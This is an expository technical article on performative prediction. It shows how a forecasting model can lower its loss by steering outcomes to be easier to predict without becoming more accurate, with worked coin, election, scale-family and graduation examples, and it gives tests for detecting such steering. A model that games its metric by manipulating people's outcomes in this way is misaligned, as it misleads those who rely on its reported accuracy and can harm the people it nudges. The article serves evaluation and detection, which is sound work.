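# Lowering prediction loss by making outcomes easier to predict instead of predicting better

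## Two ways for a prediction loss to fall

Performative prediction is prediction that changes the outcomes it is scored against. A video platform forecasts that a visitor will like a certain video and displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A traffic service forecasts a jam, drivers choose other roads, and the jam doesn't form. Forecasts of prices, elections, loan defaults and epidemics can also change outcomes. This makes it harder to measure forecasting skill by a *loss*, a number that grows with the distance between forecasts and outcomes. The loss may fall because the forecasts improved, or because the forecasts or people's responses to them made the outcomes easier to predict.

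Making outcomes easier to predict can lower the loss a lot, as an example with two coins shows. Suppose a forecaster states a probability of heads, and the loss is the squared difference between that probability and the result, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. The best forecast for a fair coin is 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.25 on every flip. For a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the best forecast is 0.9, which gives a loss of 0.01 on heads and 0.81 on tails, an average of 0.09. A forecaster who can swap the fair coin for the biased one therefore cuts the loss by almost two thirds with no gain in skill. Even a poor forecast of 0.6 for the biased coin gives an average loss of 0.18, which is lower than the best forecast achieves on the fair coin.

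Better prediction can produce the same figures. The following coin example is adapted from *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026). Half the coins in a bag land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A forecaster who cannot tell them apart can do no better than to predict 0.5, for an expected loss of 0.25. One who learns to recognise the two types predicts 0.9 or 0.1, for an expected loss of 0.09. The loss again falls from 0.25 to 0.09, so we cannot tell from these two numbers whether the forecaster learned to tell the coins apart or tampered with them.

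The difference matters to anyone who relies on the forecasts. *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification* (Shmueli and Tafti, 2020) describes a hypothetical platform that wants to sell an insurer risk scores for drivers, where risk means how much a driver uses the app at the wheel. The platform forecasts each driver's usage a week ahead for a trial group. During that week it adjusts its notifications to push each driver toward the forecast, and then it shows the insurer how small the errors were. The insurer pays for accuracy that may not hold for other drivers, and some drivers in the trial group have become more dangerous because the platform pushed them toward forecasts of heavier use. Platforms already have the tools to do this.

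### Risk when the model moves the data

The standard vocabulary for such cases comes from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021; first appeared in 2020). Let θ be a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its forecasts, and let D be a distribution of data, meaning how often each combination of known features and outcome occurs. The *risk* R(θ, D) is the average loss of model θ on data from D. Ordinary machine learning treats D as fixed and looks for the θ with the lowest risk.

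Perdomo and colleagues let D depend on the model. Their running example is a bank that forecasts a high risk of default for an applicant and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Two different scoring models would leave the bank with two different sets of repayment records. The *distribution map* D(θ) expresses this dependence: it gives the distribution of data that results when model θ is in use. A model's *performative risk* is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

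PR(θ) = R(θ, D(θ))

The map is a simplification. It has no memory, so a given model always brings about the same data each time it is deployed, and it leaves out every other reason why data might change. It also doesn't specify a mechanism, so it can cover feedback in either direction. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), two of the framework's founders, class the recommended video as self-fulfilling and the traffic forecast as self-negating in their survey *Performative Prediction*. Hospitals have both kinds of feedback. Fybish and Susnjak (2025) point out in *When Predictions Shape Reality* that a forecast that a patient will probably die can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, while a forecast that a patient will soon be back in hospital can trigger follow-up care that prevents the readmission.

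When the data depend on the model, "the best model" can mean two things. A *stable model* θ* is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. It minimises R(θ, D(θ*)) over θ, with the data held fixed at D(θ*). An *optimal model* minimises the performative risk R(θ, D(θ)), where the data change with the model.

A coin example from the founding paper, with illustrative figures here, shows the difference between predicting better and making outcomes easier to predict. Without any influence from forecasts, the event happens in 70% of cases of one type and 30% of cases of another. A model forecasts 50% plus some margin for the first type and 50% minus the same margin for the second. The true probability then moves in the forecast's direction by a fifth of the margin, so the *feedback strength* α is 0.2. For the first type, a forecast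 of 70% raises the true probability from 70% to 74%. Retraining on the new data gives a forecast of 74%, which raises the true probability to 74.8%. Repeated retraining settles on the *stable model*, which forecasts 75%, matches the true probability exactly and has an average loss of 0.1875.

The optimal model forecasts 83.3%, but the true probability under it is only 76.7%. Its loss, 0.1833, is still lower than the stable model's because the exaggerated forecast moves the true probability further from 50%, which reduces the loss by more than the forecast error adds. In general, if μ is the margin with no feedback, the stable margin is μ/(1 − α) and the optimal margin is μ/(1 − 2α).

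Squared loss is a *proper* scoring rule, which means that forecasters minimise it by reporting the true probability, provided they cannot influence the event. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, trace an explicit statement of this condition to a 1956 paper. They prove that without it, the classical scoring rules in general no longer reward correct forecasts.

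It is easier to check whether a model is stable than whether it is optimal, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. To check stability, one collects data while the model is in use, fits the best model to them and sees whether the same model comes out. To check optimality, one would have to know what data every other model would have produced. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining reaches a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (it curves upward everywhere by at least a fixed amount) and the data respond only weakly to changes in the model. Under similar conditions, stable and optimal models lie close together. If any one of the conditions for retraining fails, retraining may never settle on a model.

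### Learning and steering, error and uncertainty

Suppose that model φ is now in use and someone proposes to replace it with θ. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner rewrite the performative risk of the new model by adding and subtracting one term:

PR(θ) = R(θ, D(φ)) + [R(θ, D(θ)) − R(θ, D(φ))]

The first part is the new model's loss on the data distribution under the old model, D(φ). Lowering it is *learning*, which means fitting a given distribution better. The part in brackets is the change in the new model's loss when its deployment moves the data from D(φ) to D(θ). Making this change negative is *steering*, which means lowering the loss by changing the distribution the model is scored on. The identity is a tautology, so it holds for any two models. The part in brackets can also be positive, as when a navigation service sends so many drivers down the fastest road that the trip takes longer than it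 predicted.

A second split concerns a single distribution. If an event has true probability p and the forecast is q, the expected squared loss is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is the *error*, which is zero for a correct forecast. The second is the *irreducible uncertainty*, the loss that remains even with a correct forecast: 0.25 for the fair coin and 0.09 for the 90% coin. When the outcome is a number and the forecast is its mean, the variance of the outcome replaces p(1 − p), as *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) notes. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give the corresponding split for every proper loss, including the logarithmic loss used to train many classifiers. In *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025) point out the consequence for performative prediction. If forecasts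 cannot affect p, minimising the loss means minimising the error, but if they can, lowering the uncertainty can also reduce the loss.

Irreducible uncertainty is relative to what the forecaster can observe, as Charpentier and Fernandes Machado make explicit. It was 0.25 for the forecaster who could not tell the coins in the bag apart and 0.09 for the one who could. A model that gains new features will therefore show less irreducible uncertainty even if nobody has steered the outcomes, so comparisons over time make sense only when the available information is held fixed.

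It is tempting to match the two splits, with learning as the fall in error and steering as the fall in uncertainty. They do not match. Applying the second split to both terms in the bracket gives the exact relation:

steering part = change in irreducible uncertainty + change in the new model's error,

with each change taken as the data go from D(φ) to D(θ). Say that a coin lands heads 30% of the time under the old model, and that the new model forecasts 70% and thereby turns it into a 70% coin. On the old coin the forecast would have cost 0.37; on the new one it costs 0.21. The saving of 0.16 is all steering, but the irreducible uncertainty was 0.21 before and is 0.21 after. The coin is no easier to predict. It has merely come round to a wrong forecast.

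The opposite mismatch can also occur. Deploying a model that always predicts 50% might, as a side effect, turn a fair coin into one that lands heads 90% of the time. A 50% forecast has a loss of 0.25 on any coin, so the steering part is zero even though the uncertainty has dropped from 0.25 to 0.09. If the model is then retrained to predict 90% and the coin stays the same, the loss falls to 0.09. Measured against the 50% model, that whole drop counts as learning. Frequent retraining can therefore make a change in the world look like a gain in skill, so anyone using the first split has to choose φ carefully, perhaps by going back to data from before any model was in use.

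### From economic forecasts to machine learning

Economists met this problem long before machine learning researchers did. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, published a book arguing that economic forecasting as then practised was impossible. Friedman (2014) describes two of the book's arguments in *Fortune Tellers*. The first was that an economy is too complex to show regular patterns. The second was that, even if the forecaster had a perfect theory, any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure." Morgenstern compared the situation to Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty each trying to guess the other's next move, and thought that adding more people only made it worse. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, he held that this problem affects social forecasts in general and distinguishes them from forecasts of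 natural events.

The reply came in 1954, from Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, who wrote about prices, and from Herbert Simon, who wrote about election polls. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private forecasts, which have no effect, from public ones, which may have some, and asked when a public forecast can still come true. Let the forecast f and the outcome both lie between 0 and 1, and let g(f) be the outcome that follows when someone publishes f. At f = 0 the outcome cannot lie below the forecast, and at f = 1 it cannot lie above it. If g is continuous, the gap g(f) − f must pass through zero somewhere in between, and at that point the forecast is correct. (With several variables at once, the same conclusion follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.)

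Suppose a candidate would get 60% of the vote if nobody published a poll, but voters favour the underdog, so each point above 50% in a published forecast lowers the candidate's share by half a point. If a pollster publishes 60%, the candidate will get 55%, whereas a published forecast of 56.7% will match the result.

This refutes the claim that a public forecast must always defeat itself. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still maintained that most self-defeating forecasts have at least one correct version. Knowing that a correct version exists is less help to a working forecaster. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that finding the correct forecast requires knowing the whole response function, including how far people will believe the announcement, so it may exist but never be found. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability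 of economic events*, showed that under uncertainty a statistically correct public forecast may not exist even in well-behaved economies, unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

Continuity also matters, because there may be no correct forecast if the outcome jumps as the forecast changes. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, a government imposes social distancing if the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases exceeds one half, and distancing always works. A forecast above one half then leads to few cases and a forecast of one half or less leads to many, so every possible forecast is wrong. They propose forecasting cases separately for each policy, since the forecast affects cases only through the policy.

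Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon studied whether a forecast could be true. In their models the forecast completely determines the outcome, so a forecast that comes true has no loss left for steering to reduce. Perdomo and colleagues brought the problem into machine learning, where practitioners had mostly treated it as unexplained drift in the data and responded by retraining. In this new setting, many predictions about individuals replaced one central forecast of an aggregate, and outcomes kept some randomness even under a correct forecast. Because of that randomness, the exaggerated forecast of 83.3% had a lower loss than the true one.

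Anyone evaluating a predictive system with this much influence first needs to know whether steering would lower its loss at all. The answer differs between forecasts of a number and forecasts of a yes-or-no event. It may also depend on whether a forecast can move people from one self-fulfilling outcome to another that is easier to predict or, for a recommender, on whether changing its users' preferences brings any gain. If steering would lower the loss, the evaluator needs to know whether the training procedure will find it. If the loss has already fallen, they need to know how much of the fall came from accuracy and how much steering could have contributed at most. Recommendation systems have been running long enough to provide field evidence on whether they make people's choices more alike or push them toward opposite extremes. Both that evidence and the theory bear on the much larger claim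 that powerful predictive AI would make the world itself more predictable.

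## Checking whether steering pays when the outcome is a number

A forecast can change numbers such as prices, travel times, vote margins and the minutes a person spends on an app. It may change a number's average, its spread, or both. Under squared loss, changing the average doesn't help the forecaster as long as the model can match the new average, because a stable model already matches the average it produces. Reducing the spread lowers the loss, sometimes so much that a wrong forecast scores better than a correct one.

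### A test at the stable model

A stable model is the place to look for a gain from steering, because ordinary learning has nothing left to add there. The performative risk R(θ, D(θ)) depends on θ twice, so a small change in the parameters affects it both through the forecasts and through the data. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, write its slope as a sum:

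slope of PR(θ) = model term + data term

The model term is the slope when the forecasts change and the data stay fixed. Ordinary training follows only this slope. The data term is the slope when the data respond while the scored model stays fixed. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems under Performative Prediction* (Hamaguchi, Hikima and colleagues, 2026) describes the data term as the indirect effect of the distribution shift.

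A stable model is the best fit to its own data, so unless it sits at the edge of the allowed parameter range, its model term is zero and only the data term remains. Steering therefore lowers the performative risk to first order, meaning for small changes, only if moving the distribution changes the stable model's loss. If it does, a small enough step in the right direction lowers the performative risk, even though the new model fits the old data worse.

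An evaluator can test whether steering lowers the loss by using a slightly different model for a while, collecting the outcomes, and scoring the stable model on them. If the stable model's loss has changed by more than chance would explain, steering in that direction or the opposite one lowers the loss. The test needs data from only one nearby model for each direction in which the parameters can move. If there are many parameters, or if outcomes respond weakly to the model, the change may be too small to distinguish from sampling noise.

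For squared loss the data term has a simple form. Suppose that a forecaster issues a single number θ for an outcome z, and let m(φ) and v(φ) be the mean and variance of z when φ is in use. Then

R(θ, D(φ)) = (θ − m(φ))² + v(φ),

which is the error plus the irreducible uncertainty. The data term is the derivative with respect to φ:

2(m(φ) − θ)·m′(φ) + v′(φ)

A stable forecast equals the mean it brings about, so m(θ) − θ is zero and only v′(θ) is left in the derivative of the loss. Steering therefore lowers the loss to first order only if the variance depends on θ. How strongly the forecast moves the mean makes no first-order difference, because a small gap between forecast and mean adds only its square to the loss.

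The same reasoning applies to forecasts that use features of each case, if the model is flexible enough to match the mean outcome for every combination of features. The relevant variance is then the average variance of the outcome given the features. Deploying the model can lower it by making outcomes vary less among people with the same features, or by moving people toward features for which outcomes already varied less.

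A result of zero doesn't rule out a gain from a larger change. Suppose the mean is always 10 and the variance is 4/(1 + (θ − 10)²), so outcomes vary most when the forecast θ equals the mean. The variance curve is flat at θ = 10, so the test gives zero. At a forecast of 11, the squared distance from the mean is 1 and the variance is 2, for a total loss of 3 instead of 4.

One way to exclude such cases is to show that the variance is the same under every forecast. Zhao (2022), in *Optimizing the Performative Risk under Weak Convexity Assumptions*, notes more generally that stable models are optimal if the lowest achievable loss is the same on every distribution that deployment can produce. This is because no model's performative risk can be less than the lowest loss achievable on the data its deployment produces, and a stable model attains that minimum.

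The test also needs a stable model to start from, and one may not exist if the outcome jumps as the forecast changes, as in the social-distancing example. In a similar case from Perdomo and colleagues, retraining alternates forever between forecasts of 0 and 1, while the optimal forecast is 0.5. According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), such jumps are common in practice because decision-makers often act when a prediction crosses a threshold.

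### When the forecast moves the average

In a *location family*, deployment shifts the centre of the data and leaves their spread alone. Let z be normally distributed with mean a + bθ and variance σ². The stable forecast solves θ = a + bθ, which gives θ = a/(1 − b) as long as b is not 1. The performative risk is

PR(θ) = (a − (1 − b)θ)² + σ²,

and its squared part is zero at the same θ. The stable and optimal models coincide, both have a loss of σ², and steering gains nothing, however large b is.

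The steering part can still be large here when a new model is compared with an older one, because the mean may move to match a wrong forecast, as it did with the 30% coin. Testing whether a forecaster gains anything from influence requires a comparison with the stable model, whose error is already zero.

Retraining may still fail to reach that model. Each round multiplies the distance from the stable forecast by b, so the forecasts move further from it every round if b is greater than 1 or less than −1. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows this for a = 0 and is the source of most of the theory about when steering lowers the loss for forecasts of numbers and when the optimal model can be found.

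Moving the average does leave something to gain if the model cannot follow it. Miller and colleagues give a stylised example about forecasting the winning margin in an election, where a forecast of a large margin keeps some voters at home. A version with one feature shows what happens:

y = βx + μθ + noise

Here x has mean zero and variance 1, the noise has variance 1, and the model forecasts θx. It has no *intercept*, a constant that it could add to every forecast. With half the squared error as the loss, as in the paper, model θ has the following loss on the data from model φ:

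R(θ, D(φ)) = ½[(β − θ)² + μ²φ² + 1]

The three parts of the loss come from the wrong slope, the uniform shift and the noise. Let β = 2 and μ = 1. Retraining can adjust only the slope, and the best slope is 2 whatever the shift, so the stable model is θ = 2. Deploying it raises every outcome by 2, which the model cannot match, so its loss is ½(0 + 4 + 1) = 2.5. Minimising the performative risk gives θ = β/(1 + μ²) = 1, with a loss of ½(1 + 1 + 1) = 1.5. This optimal model has the wrong slope, but it raises outcomes by only 1.

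The 40% gain comes entirely from reducing an error that the model's form prevented it from correcting. The noise has variance 1 under both models and adds 0.5 to the loss of each. Suppose we add an intercept c, so that the model forecasts θx + c, while the shift still depends only on θ. The stable model is then θ = 2 with c = 2, and its loss is 0.5. No model can have a lower loss, so steering can't improve on it. This loss is also far lower than that of the best steering model without an intercept.

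Zhao's condition gives the same answer if "lowest achievable" means achievable by the type of model in use. Without the intercept, the lowest achievable loss is ½(1 + μ²φ²), which changes with the deployed model. With the intercept, it is always 0.5. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner list the model's limited flexibility as one of the differences between machine learning and the economists' forecasting problem, and they derive the gap between stable and optimal models from it.

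A penalty on large parameters, a common guard against overfitting, can also create a gap between the losses from retraining and steering. Izzo and colleagues simulated a regression in which the true slope depends on the model's slope θ, with y = (a₀ + a₁θ)x + noise. Their method, which follows both the model term and the data term, reached a loss more than ten times lower than retraining did. But their loss included a penalty proportional to θ². Without the penalty, the stable slope a₀/(1 − a₁) equals the true slope, only noise remains, and steering can't lower the loss. The penalty keeps the stable slope closer to zero than the true one, which leaves an error that steering can reduce. The tenfold improvement therefore depends on the penalty, and we shouldn't expect it from accurate forecasting models in general.

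The conclusion about location families also depends on the loss being a forecasting loss. Suppose a seller sets a price θ, average demand is 10 − θ, and the loss is minus the revenue. The best price is 5, which brings in 25. The stable price is 10, because nobody buys at that price and, with demand held at zero, every price earns the same. Izzo and colleagues also find that the stable point is twice the optimal point in a general version of this problem. Moving the average matters to the seller because revenue is proportional to demand, while squared loss depends only on the gap between outcome and forecast.

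### When the forecast changes the spread

In a *scale family*, deployment stretches or shrinks the spread of the data. Miller and colleagues take an outcome with a fixed mean μ and a standard deviation of εθ, so a higher forecast makes the outcome more variable. One could imagine a price forecast that attracts speculators, whose trades make the price swing more widely around an unchanged average. With squared loss,

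PR(θ) = (θ − μ)² + ε²θ²

The mean stays at μ whatever the forecast, so the stable forecast is μ. The variance rises with θ, so the data term is positive and a forecast slightly below μ has a lower expected loss. The optimal forecast is μ/(1 + ε²).

With μ = 10 and ε = 0.5, the stable forecast of 10 matches the mean outcome, so its expected loss is the outcome's variance, 25. The optimal forecast is 8. It misses the mean by 2, which adds a squared error of 4, but it lowers the variance to 16. The total loss is 20, which is 20% lower than with the stable forecast.

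The general fraction follows in a few steps. The stable model's loss is ε²μ². For the optimal model, the squared error is ε⁴μ²/(1 + ε²)² and the variance is ε²μ²/(1 + ε²)², and these add up to ε²μ²/(1 + ε²). Dividing by the stable loss leaves 1/(1 + ε²), so steering saves a fraction

ε²/(1 + ε²)

of the loss. That is about 1% for ε = 0.1, half for ε = 1 and 80% for ε = 2. Any noise that the forecast cannot affect dilutes the saving. If the example with a mean of 10 had an additional variance of 75 from other causes, the optimal forecast would still be 8, but the loss would fall only from 100 to 95.

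The optimal forecast falls short of the mean by the same fraction, ε²/(1 + ε²), so in this family a steering model's forecasts are detectably biased. Comparing them with the results would show forecasts of 8 where outcomes average 10, and retraining the model would bring the forecast back to 10.

Another example from Miller and colleagues leaves no such trace. Let x be a positive feature, and let y be θx multiplied by an exponential random variable with mean 1 and variance 1. The outcome has mean θx and variance θ²x². A model that forecasts θx is right about the mean whatever θ is, so every model is stable. With half the squared error as the loss, the performative risk is ½θ² times the average of x², so halving θ cuts the loss by three quarters. The optimum is θ = 0, where the model predicts zero for everyone, which makes every outcome zero.

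Comparing these forecasts with outcomes would reveal no error at any value of θ, and retraining would never change the model. The only sign of steering would be that the outcomes had shrunk. Miller and colleagues present the example as a toy problem, but note that real forecasts can also be self-fulfilling, as when a student expected to do badly in an exam gives up studying. The loss disappears completely only if outcomes follow the forecast all the way to zero and lose all their spread on the way, which exam marks are unlikely to do.

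A milder version is more plausible, since many quantities that cannot fall below zero, such as counts and incomes, vary more when their average is higher. Suppose that a count has a mean of 5 + 0.5θ, where θ is the forecast, and a variance equal to its mean, as in the standard Poisson model of counts. The stable forecast is 10, with a loss of 10. The optimal forecast is 9, with a loss of 9.75, made up of a variance of 9.5 and a squared gap of 0.25 between the forecast and the mean. Steering reduces the loss by only 2.5% here, and it does so because lowering the average also lowers the variance.

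### When the optimum can be found

The slope at a stable model shows which way the loss falls nearby. Whether a much better model lies further away depends on the shape of the whole performative risk. If the risk is *convex*, meaning that it curves upward like a bowl or is flat, any model where the slope is zero is optimal, so steering cannot improve on a stable model whose data term is zero. Under convexity, a procedure that keeps moving downhill can also reach the optimum, although it must first determine which way is downhill.

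A convex loss is not enough to make the performative risk convex. Miller and colleagues add a condition that they call *mixture dominance*. Choose any model θ₀ and keep scoring that one model while deploying others. Deploy θ, then θ′, and average the two losses of θ₀. Mixture dominance requires that deploying a blend of θ and θ′ gives θ₀ a loss no higher than this average. For every weight w between 0 and 1,

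R(θ₀, D(wθ + (1 − w)θ′)) ≤ w·R(θ₀, D(θ)) + (1 − w)·R(θ₀, D(θ′))

In other words, the loss of a fixed model must be convex in the model that produces the data. Location and scale families satisfy this condition whenever the loss is convex in the outcome. So do yes-or-no events whose probability is linear in the parameters. The earlier example with variance 4/(1 + (θ − 10)²) violates the condition, because a fixed forecast of 10 has a loss of 2 when the deployed forecast is 9 or 11 but a loss of 4 at the midpoint, when the deployed forecast is 10.

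The theorem uses three more constants (β and ε now have new, general meanings):

- γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upward in the parameters.
- β limits how fast the slope of the loss in θ changes as the outcome changes.
- ε, the *sensitivity*, limits how far the data move, on average, per unit change in θ.

Miller and colleagues prove that, under mixture dominance, the performative risk has a curvature of at least γ − 2εβ, so it is convex if ε is at most γ/(2β).

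With a single parameter and smooth functions, the reason is that the curvature of R(θ, D(θ)) has three parts. Changing the forecasts on fixed data contributes at least γ, and changing the data under a fixed model contributes at least zero, by mixture dominance. The interaction between the two changes enters twice and can subtract up to εβ each time.

Perdomo and colleagues had proved that retraining converges to a stable model if ε is below γ/β, which is twice the convexity threshold. When ε is between the two thresholds, retraining can converge to the worst model available. In Miller and colleagues' example of this, the outcome z always equals εθ and the loss is −βθz + ½γθ², so the performative risk is (γ/2 − εβ)θ². If β and γ are 1, ε is 0.75, and θ ranges from −1 to 1, the performative risk is −0.25θ², which is highest at θ = 0, the only stable model. Retraining from θ = 1 gives 0.75,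 then 0.56, then 0.42, and the loss rises each time.

Both the model term and the data term are zero at θ = 0, so the first-order test doesn't detect the gain. The general guarantee that stable and optimal models lie close together doesn't help either, because its bound on their distance is 1.5 in this example, and no model in the range is more than 1 away from the stable one. Widening the range of θ can make the gap in loss arbitrarily large.

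The example is less alarming for ordinary forecasting than it looks, because its loss includes more than forecast error. With β and γ equal to 1, the loss equals ½(z − θ)² − ½z², which is half the squared error minus a term that depends only on the outcome. On fixed data, that extra term is the same for every model, so it doesn't affect learning. Once a model can move z, the term rewards large outcomes. Without it, the performative risk would be ½(1 − ε)²θ², and the stable model would be optimal. So two losses that rank models identically on any fixed dataset can differ in whether steering the outcome lowers the loss.

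Miller and colleagues suggest using this. A lender could add a penalty that depends only on the outcomes, such as one that grows as the average default rate moves away from a low target. The penalty would not change the set of stable models or the results of retraining, but it would move the optimum toward models that lead to fewer defaults.

For location and scale families, Miller and colleagues prove a stronger result that uses γ_z, which measures how sharply the loss curves in the outcome. The curvature of the performative risk is at least γ − β²/γ_z, however large ε is. When the loss is half the squared error of a single forecast number, all three constants are 1 and the bound is zero, so the performative risk is convex. This covers the location and scale examples with a single forecast number. Miller and colleagues also show directly that the performative risk in the election example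 is always convex.

Convexity makes the optimum easier to find but no closer to the stable model. In the scale family, the difference in loss between the two is ε⁴μ²/(1 + ε²), which grows without limit as μ grows. Zhao replaces strong convexity of the loss with weaker conditions that need to hold only at the optimum, but the proofs assume that the optimal model is also stable. In that case the stable model already has the lowest possible performative risk, so steering cannot reduce the risk further.

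## Checking whether steering pays when the outcome is yes or no

The probability of a yes-or-no event determines the spread of its outcomes, so a forecast that changes the probability also changes the irreducible uncertainty. The test at a stable model will show a gain from steering unless the forecast has no influence or the event happens exactly half the time. The gain may be tiny, so an evaluator needs to know its size.

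Tsoy and colleagues calculate the size in a model that they can solve exactly. The outcome is 1/2 if the event happens and −1/2 if it doesn't, so an event with a probability of 60% has a mean of 0.1. The forecast θ uses the same scale. Let s be the undisturbed mean. Publishing θ moves the mean a fraction α of the way from s to θ:

p = s + α(θ − s)

If the undisturbed probability is 60% and α is 0.3, a forecast of 70% raises the probability to 63%. On this scale, the error and the irreducible uncertainty add up to an expected squared loss of

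(θ − p)² + (1/4 − p²)

The second term is largest when p is zero, meaning the event is a coin flip, and is zero when p is 1/2 or −1/2. A forecaster who can move p therefore gains by moving it toward an extreme, and the nearer one is usually easier to reach.

An honest forecast of θ = s leaves the mean at s. It is the stable model for any α other than 1, and its loss is 1/4 − s². For the 60% event that is 0.24, which is 0.01 less than the loss from always saying 50%. This 0.01 is what honest forecasting is worth here, and it makes a useful yardstick for steering. (In the founding paper's coin example, the baseline is the probability under a 50% forecast, so even an honest forecast moves it. Replacing μ in those formulas with (1 − α)s gives the ones below.)

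### How much the best forecast gains

Substituting the response into the loss gives

1/4 + (1 − 2α)θ² − 2(1 − α)sθ

If α is below one half, this curves upward in θ and has its lowest point at

θ = (1 − α)s / (1 − 2α)

At that forecast the loss is 1/4 − (1 − α)²s²/(1 − 2α), which is α²s²/(1 − 2α) lower than with honest forecasting. The best forecast is 100% if the formula gives a θ above 1/2 and 0% if it gives a θ below −1/2.

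For the 60% event with α = 0.3, the best forecast is 67.5% and the true probability becomes 62.25%. The exaggeration adds an error of 0.0028, but the uncertainty falls by 0.0050, so the loss drops from 0.24 to 0.23775. The gain rises steeply as the feedback gets stronger:

| Feedback strength α | Best forecast | True probability | Loss | Gain over honest forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 61.25% | 60.1% | 0.2399 | 0.0001 |
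| 0.3 | 67.5% | 62.25% | 0.23775 | 0.00225 |
| 0.4 | 80% | 68% | 0.232 | 0.008 |
| 0.45 | 100% | 78% | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| 0.6 | 100% | 84% | 0.16 | 0.08 |

Steering adds about 1% to honest forecasting's gain over always forecasting 50% when α = 0.1, almost 25% when α = 0.3, and 200% when α = 0.45. The best forecast rises from 80% at α = 0.4 to 100% at α = 0.45.

The more likely an event already is, the less feedback it takes for 100% to become the best forecast. This happens once α reaches (1/2 − s)/(1 − s), which is 0.44 for an event with an undisturbed probability of 60%, 0.29 for one at 80% and 0.17 for one at 90%.

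If α is above one half, the loss is concave in θ, so the best forecast is always 0% or 100%, even for an event with an undisturbed probability of 50%. With α = 0.6, a forecast of 100% raises that probability to 80% and cuts the loss from 0.25 to 0.20. A forecast of 0% lowers the probability to 20% and gives the same loss, so minimizing the loss doesn't favor either outcome.

### Groups that move apart and groups that move together

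Suppose two groups have undisturbed probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the forecaster makes a separate forecast for each. With α = 0.45, the best forecasts are 100% and 0%, and the true probabilities become 78% and 22%. The gap between the groups grows from 20 points to 56. This movement of people's choices toward opposite ends is called *polarization*. With α = 0.3, the gap grows only to 24.5 points.

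A wider gap also makes it easier to rank people by how likely the event is, so standard measures of a model's quality improve. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* describes the same danger in medicine, where a model can stay accurate after deployment and still do harm. The paper adds that a loss of ranking ability may be a good sign, because if doctors successfully treat the patients with the highest forecast risk, those patients end up faring much like the others.

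A shared forecast has the opposite effect. If the forecaster publishes one θ for both groups, their means become (1 − α)s₁ + αθ and (1 − α)s₂ + αθ, so the distance between them shrinks by the factor 1 − α whatever θ is. For groups at 70% and 50%, with α = 0.45, an honest shared forecast of 60% moves them to 65.5% and 54.5%. The best shared forecast depends only on the average of the two groups. Here it is 100%, which moves them to 83.5% and 72.5%. The gap is 11 points in both cases. This narrowing, or *homogenization*, happens without any steering, but both groups shift toward 100% only if the forecaster optimises.

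Polarization and homogenization can occur in the same population. In the first example, everyone in the 60% group sees the same forecast of 100%, so a member at 70% and a member at 50% move closer together even as their group moves away from the other group. The effect an evaluator observes will depend on how finely the model distinguishes people. An evaluator would see only polarization when comparing group averages, and only homogenization when comparing members of a single group.

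### When outcomes move against the forecast

Negative feedback makes α negative. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe American school districts that forecast each student's chance of graduating and give extra help to those with low chances, so a lower forecast makes graduation more likely. Suppose α is −0.5 and a student would have a 40% chance under an honest forecast. The formula gives a best forecast of 42.5%. The school then offers a little less help, and the true chance falls to 38.75%. A student at 60% gets a forecast of 57.5% and ends up at 61.25%. The forecasts are now too moderate instead of too extreme, but the probabilities still move away from 50%. A model trained to minimise its loss in this setting would lead schools to give less help to the students who need it most.

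Road traffic works in a similar way. An app that understates the chance of a likely jam keeps more drivers on the road, which makes the jam more likely. But the gains are small. With α = −0.5, steering lowers the loss on a 60% event by 0.00125, compared with 0.04 when α = 0.5. An evaluator who finds negative feedback therefore has less reason to expect steering than one who finds positive feedback of the same strength.

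### Repeated forecasts

A forecaster usually publishes more than once, and Tsoy and colleagues treat the problem as a sequence of deployments in which the speed of deployment matters. The long-run result depends on how much of one forecast's effect remains when the next is published. A drug's published success rate may stand for years, and each edition reaches new patients, whose belief in the drug can raise their chance of improving. A traffic app, by contrast, revises its forecast within minutes, while drivers who followed the previous one are still on the road.

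Suppose first that the effect wears off completely. With α = 0.3, the best rate to publish for a drug that helps 60% of patients is 67.5%, which makes the true rate 62.25% in every edition. More data will not remove this bias of 5.25 points, because the forecaster already knows the true rate. Plain retraining would remove it. Fitting the next forecast to the observed 62.25% brings the true rate to about 60.7%, and further rounds bring both the published and true rates to 60%.

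If the effect carries over in full, each round starts from the mean that the last one left. A forecaster who minimises only the current loss multiplies the mean by (1 − α)²/(1 − 2α) in every round, which is 1.225 for α = 0.3. The probability goes from 60% to 62.25%, 65.0%, 68.4% and 72.5%. By the seventh round the best forecast is 100%, and the probability keeps climbing toward it. The bias disappears in the long run, but only because the event comes to match the forecast. The multiplier is above 1 for every α below one half except zero, so even weak feedback of either sign pushes the probability away from 50% if nothing pulls it back. For negative feedback of −0.5, the multiplier is 1.125.

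If only part of the shift wears off between rounds, the forecast and the true probability both settle. With α = 0.3 and half of the shift wearing off, the forecast settles at 72.6% and the true probability at 65.8%, so the forecast stays almost 7 points too high.

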